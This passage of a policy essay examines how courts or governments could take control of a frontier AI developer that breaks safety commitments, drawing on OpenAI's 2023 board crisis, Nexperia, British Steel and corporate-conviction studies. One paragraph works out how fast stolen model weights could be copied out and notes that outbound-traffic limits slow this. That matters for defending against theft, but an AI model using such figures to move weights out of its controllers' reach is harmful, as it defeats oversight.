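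No shareholder could dismiss OpenAI's directors, and no court had ordered them to reverse their decision. But Microsoft supplied the company's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so employees who moved to Microsoft could have continued much of their work. They also had the financial motive that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes, since investors had been about to buy some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

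Evidence from Musk's lawsuit suggests that the directors had no firm plan for what would follow Altman's dismissal. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that the day after the dismissal they discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take charge, but that Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reports that the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley described concerns about Altman's truthfulness at the 2026 trial. Most employees had heard little about these concerns when they signed the letter. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal in 2024 attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

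A court would have published its reasons before replacing anyone permanently. It might have temporarily stopped Altman from recruiting OpenAI's staff, and it could have bound Microsoft if Microsoft was a party to the case or helped him defeat the order. But it could not have made 700 people keep working for a board they distrusted. They might have reacted less strongly if the order had only taken voting rights from a founder who no longer ran the company, like Page or Brin at Google.

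### What a successor needs

| Asset | What an order can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Transfer them and forbid copying | Someone keeps a copy that nobody finds |
| Staff | Protect trade secrets and preserve share awards | Anyone can resign |
| Computing contracts | Keep the developer bound to them | Suppliers may have the right to leave or renegotiate |
| Security clearances | Make the old managers cooperate | The government may not clear the new ones |
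| Customers | Preserve existing contracts | Many can send new work to a competitor within days |

The weights are the easiest of these to transfer and also the easiest to steal. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. At 10 gigabits per second, someone could copy it in about 27 minutes. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, copying it would take more than 18 days. Anthropic has described using such limits against theft, but whoever runs the company can usually change them.

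A court would therefore need to secure the weights before the controller learned of the case. Federal trade secret law already lets a judge order a seizure without notice in extraordinary circumstances, but it does so to protect the secret's owner, which here would be the developer itself. Some copies are also legitimate. Cloud companies host models for their customers, and Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. A removed owner might also keep the technology and license it to the company's new owners, as ByteDance did with TikTok's algorithm.

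Staff are harder to keep because California, where most American developers have their main offices, does not enforce employees' agreements not to join a competitor. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI startup, including its chief executive, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection remained a company and kept its shareholders, but it stopped competing to build the most advanced models. After a forced change of control, another company could hire a developer's researchers in the same way without buying any shares. A court could discourage employees from leaving by reserving shares for those who stayed two years, but the shares would be worth little if employees expected their colleagues to leave.

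Suppliers often negotiate a right to end a contract if control of the customer changes. An American bankruptcy court can override many such clauses when it transfers a contract, provided the new owner shows that it will perform. Outside bankruptcy, a successor has less protection and might have to accept worse terms. It would also inherit the developer's spending commitments. Anthropic has $895 billion of these, or about $245 million a day if spread evenly over ten years. A successor who wanted to train fewer models would still owe much of that, so even a cautious one would be under pressure to keep selling.

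A handover could interrupt a developer's classified work even if its commercial customers noticed no change. An American company's security clearance depends partly on who owns it, and its most senior managers normally need clearances of their own. A court cannot order the Defense Department to clear a successor. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials might also use their discretion over clearances to favour one candidate.

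### Four possible successors

The minority shareholders could take over fastest, since a court would only have to cancel the founder's extra votes. At Alphabet and Meta, large index-fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard would then have much of the influence. Their clients own shares in almost every listed company, so they have reason to fear a disaster that lowers the whole market. Suppose one manager's clients own 8% of a stock market worth $60 trillion. An early release that earned the developer $2 billion would bring them $160 million, but a 1% fall in the whole market would cost them $48 billion. They would lose on average if the release had more than about a 1 in 300 chance of causing such a fall.

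Index funds rarely challenge a board on a technical decision, and their managers earn fees on the funds' total value rather than a share of any loss they prevent. Shareholders who had invested only in the developer would press for growth.

A rival would have the money, the chips and people who know how to train a frontier model. But competition law forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition. American regulators measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. If five developers each had 20% of the market, the total would be 2,000. If one bought another, it would rise to 2,800. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, regulators presume that a deal is illegal if it raises the total by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800.

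Regulators sometimes make exceptions in an emergency. In 2023 JPMorgan Chase was allowed to buy the failed bank First Republic, although JPMorgan held more than 10% of American deposits and the law would normally have blocked the purchase. A developer that lost its controller for breaking safety commitments might be solvent, so a rival would find it harder to argue for an exception. If a rival did buy it, having fewer competitors might reduce the pressure to release models early, but the remaining controllers would each have more power, and the court would have rewarded the buyer for a competitor's breach.

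A trustee or foundation could hold the votes without buying the shares or earning anything from a release. American defence regulations already allow something similar. The foreign owner of an American contractor can keep the contractor eligible for classified work by handing most of its rights as owner to government-approved American citizens, while keeping the economic benefit. A court could use the same arrangement for a founder's shares, appointing trustees with AI expertise for a fixed term.

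The trustees would have no capital of their own, so they would have to persuade investors that they would not sacrifice the company. The Tropicana stayed open under its conservator for 27 months without a new owner, but a frontier developer that stopped raising money for that long would fall behind. A sale would also need a rule on whether the removed controller could bid, since when TransPerfect was sold, one of its feuding founders bought it.

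### The state as owner

A government could afford the purchase and would not need to sell quickly. Governments already own parts of some technology companies, as TLT's *AI sovereignty and the Intel precedent* describes. In 2025 the US government put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel for about 10% of its shares. It also approved US Steel's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel on the condition that it receive a golden share in US Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions. Britain has set up a Sovereign AI unit that can invest in AI companies and form joint ventures with them.

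Proposals for public stakes in AI have mostly been about money. In October 2025 Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the policies governments might consider if AI disrupted the economy quickly. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. These funds would distribute profits but not choose directors.

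None of these stakes or proposals depends on a broken safety commitment. The Intel deal comes closest, because it gives the government a warrant to buy another 5% of Intel if the company's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. A legislature could write a similar warrant for AI developers that took effect after a serious breach, but that is an inference from the Intel contract. The Intel stake would be a poor model for control, because the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

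Public ownership would put the regulator and the developer under the same government. Officials who had spent public money on a model might be reluctant to find it unsafe, and the military might want to use it without restrictions. But a state owner would face less of the investor pressure that the theory of amoral drift describes.

### Nexperia: a court takes control in a day

A Dutch court has shown that a judge can move control of a company quickly, but that this may achieve little where others control the factories. Nexperia, a company in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its owner was Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law that let a minister block some of Nexperia's decisions. Reuters' *Chinese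 court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026) says the government feared that technology, money and production assets would leave the country.

The next day, some of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes about how companies are run. They accused Zhang of favouring affiliated Chinese companies at Nexperia's expense. The law firm CMS reports that the court imposed measures that same day, and Buren, another law firm, reports that it acted within hours and without first hearing the parties.

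The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and gave an administrator control of all but one of Nexperia's shares. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says that the government did not make these decisions and that the case was separate from the minister's order. In rulings on 7, 8 and 13 October, the court found well-founded reasons to doubt that the company was being run properly. Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* lists the reasons as conflicts of interest, Zhang's conduct and the company's failure to keep certain commitments to the government.

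The Nexperia case is the closest recent parallel to a forced change of control for broken commitments, although the broken commitments were only one of several grounds and did not concern dangerous products. Under Dutch law, a public official, the advocate general at the Amsterdam court, can also start such a case by requesting an inquiry in the public interest. If the investigators find mismanagement, the court can dismiss directors. American law has no close equivalent for an ordinary company.

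Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) cites the head of Nexperia's Chinese unit as saying that a plant in Dongguan had handled about 70% of the company's shipments. China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026), the Chinese subsidiaries stopped following instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen in October, and Nexperia accused them of refusing to pay for wafers, the silicon discs that hold unfinished chips, and of opening unauthorised bank accounts. The split caused shortages because the European factories made the wafers and the Chinese ones packaged them.

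In November 2025 China let shipments resume and the Dutch minister suspended his order, but the court kept Wingtech's shares under administration. On 11 February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and left its earlier measures in place. The judges said Nexperia mainly needed stability, according to Business Reporter's *Dutch court orders Nexperia investigation, upholds decisions including Chinese CEO suspension*.

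The situation was still unstable in late 2026. Wingtech was suing Nexperia in China for 8 billion yuan, and a court in Dongguan had frozen Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia was seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a competing supply chain. The conflict had also hurt Wingtech, whose revenue for the first half of the year fell by more than 90%.

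On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia, with fines that Wingtech says could reach €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court also let its appointees ask investors about buying a majority or minority stake. The appointees deny that they want to expropriate Wingtech. Wingtech says they proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

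The court changed who controlled the Dutch company within a day, but 13 months later it was still unclear who would finally own it. A similar split is less likely at the American developers, because most of their senior staff are in the United States and none of the developers belongs to a company from a hostile country. If one did happen, it could be faster, because a breakaway AI team with a copy of the weights would only need to rent chips outside the court's reach, whereas Nexperia's Chinese arm had to find new wafer suppliers before it could work alone.

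### British Steel: control first, ownership later

The British government took control of British Steel without accusing its owner of any breach. Jingye, a Chinese company, had bought the steelmaker in 2020. By March 2025 Jingye had said it was losing £700,000 a day, turned down £500 million of government support and announced plans to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. On 31 March officials learned that someone was cancelling or diverting orders of raw materials. Without raw materials a blast furnace cools, and it is then costly and difficult to restart.

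Parliament met on Saturday 12 April and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day. The Act let the business secretary give a steel company instructions to keep it operating. Jingye had promised in 2020 to invest £1.2 billion, but the power did not depend on whether it had kept that promise. Jingye still owned every share, but the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026) describes how officials moved onto the site at once, barred Jingye's representatives and blocked their access to the company's accounts.

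British Steel appointed an interim chief executive two days later. On 25 April the site was one day from falling below its minimum stock of iron ore pellets, but supplies then recovered and both furnaces stayed lit. The company withdrew its redundancy plans. However, output fell short of its targets almost every week up to January 2026, partly because of old equipment and poor maintenance.

By the end of that month the government had spent £377 million, of which £359 million went to British Steel. That is about £1.2 million a day, though it is not directly comparable with the losses Jingye had reported. The National Audit Office credits officials with acting quickly but says they intervened without a clear exit strategy. Before the takeover, officials had advised ministers that there was no affordable way to keep making steel at Scunthorpe.

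The government and Jingye could not agree on a sale, so Parliament passed a second act, and British Steel entered public ownership on 16 July 2026. An independent valuer will decide what Jingye receives, and a minister told the House of Commons that it "could be nil", as Westminster Brief's *British Steel* records. Jingye says it lost all its shareholder rights in April 2025 without compensation. It wants full payment and has begun consultations under an investment treaty, according to Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026).

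In Britain's next steel rescue, the government also turned to state ownership. Speciality Steel UK went into liquidation in August 2025, and the government looked for a private buyer for about a year. Eastern Eye's *UK Government to Acquire Speciality Steel UK* (2026) reports that ministers decided the leading bid could not provide long-term stability and planned for the government to acquire the company. A successful AI developer would attract more bidders than a loss-making steelworks, but few of them could take on hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments.

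The British Steel case shows that a state can replace a hostile controller overnight and keep a plant running. It is a weaker precedent for enforcing AI safety commitments, because ministers took over to prevent a shutdown. A regulator that had removed an AI developer's controller might want to shut down some of the developer's work, and would then have to deal with the resulting resignations and unpaid bills.

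### Companies that survived a conviction

Some lawyers and officials fear that a harsh enough sanction will put a company out of business even if nobody intends it to. Their usual example is Arthur Andersen. To test whether that case was typical, Markoff (2012) looked at publicly traded companies convicted of crimes in the United States between 2001 and 2010. He found none that failed because of the conviction, as he reports in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*.

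Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the counts from a draft of the study. Of 51 convicted companies, 36 were still in business and listed on the same stock exchange, and had not merged or changed their names. Another 11 had merged or been bought on favourable terms. The other four had failed, but Markoff judged that the convictions were not the reason.

The result is encouraging, but prosecutors may have spared the most fragile companies by offering them settlements instead. The sample is also so small that, even with no failures among 51 companies, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. And a conviction usually leaves the shareholders and most of the staff in place, so it is less disruptive than a forced change of control.

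Markoff himself would treat a company differently if a conviction threatened its core business. Andersen's core business was auditing, and Ainslie notes in *Indicting corporations revisited* that the firm agreed to stop auditing public companies after its conviction, which in effect closed it. A frontier developer that lost its controller could keep selling the models it had already trained, so it would probably last longer than Andersen did. But its core business is training the next model, and the researchers it needs for that could leave the same week control changed.
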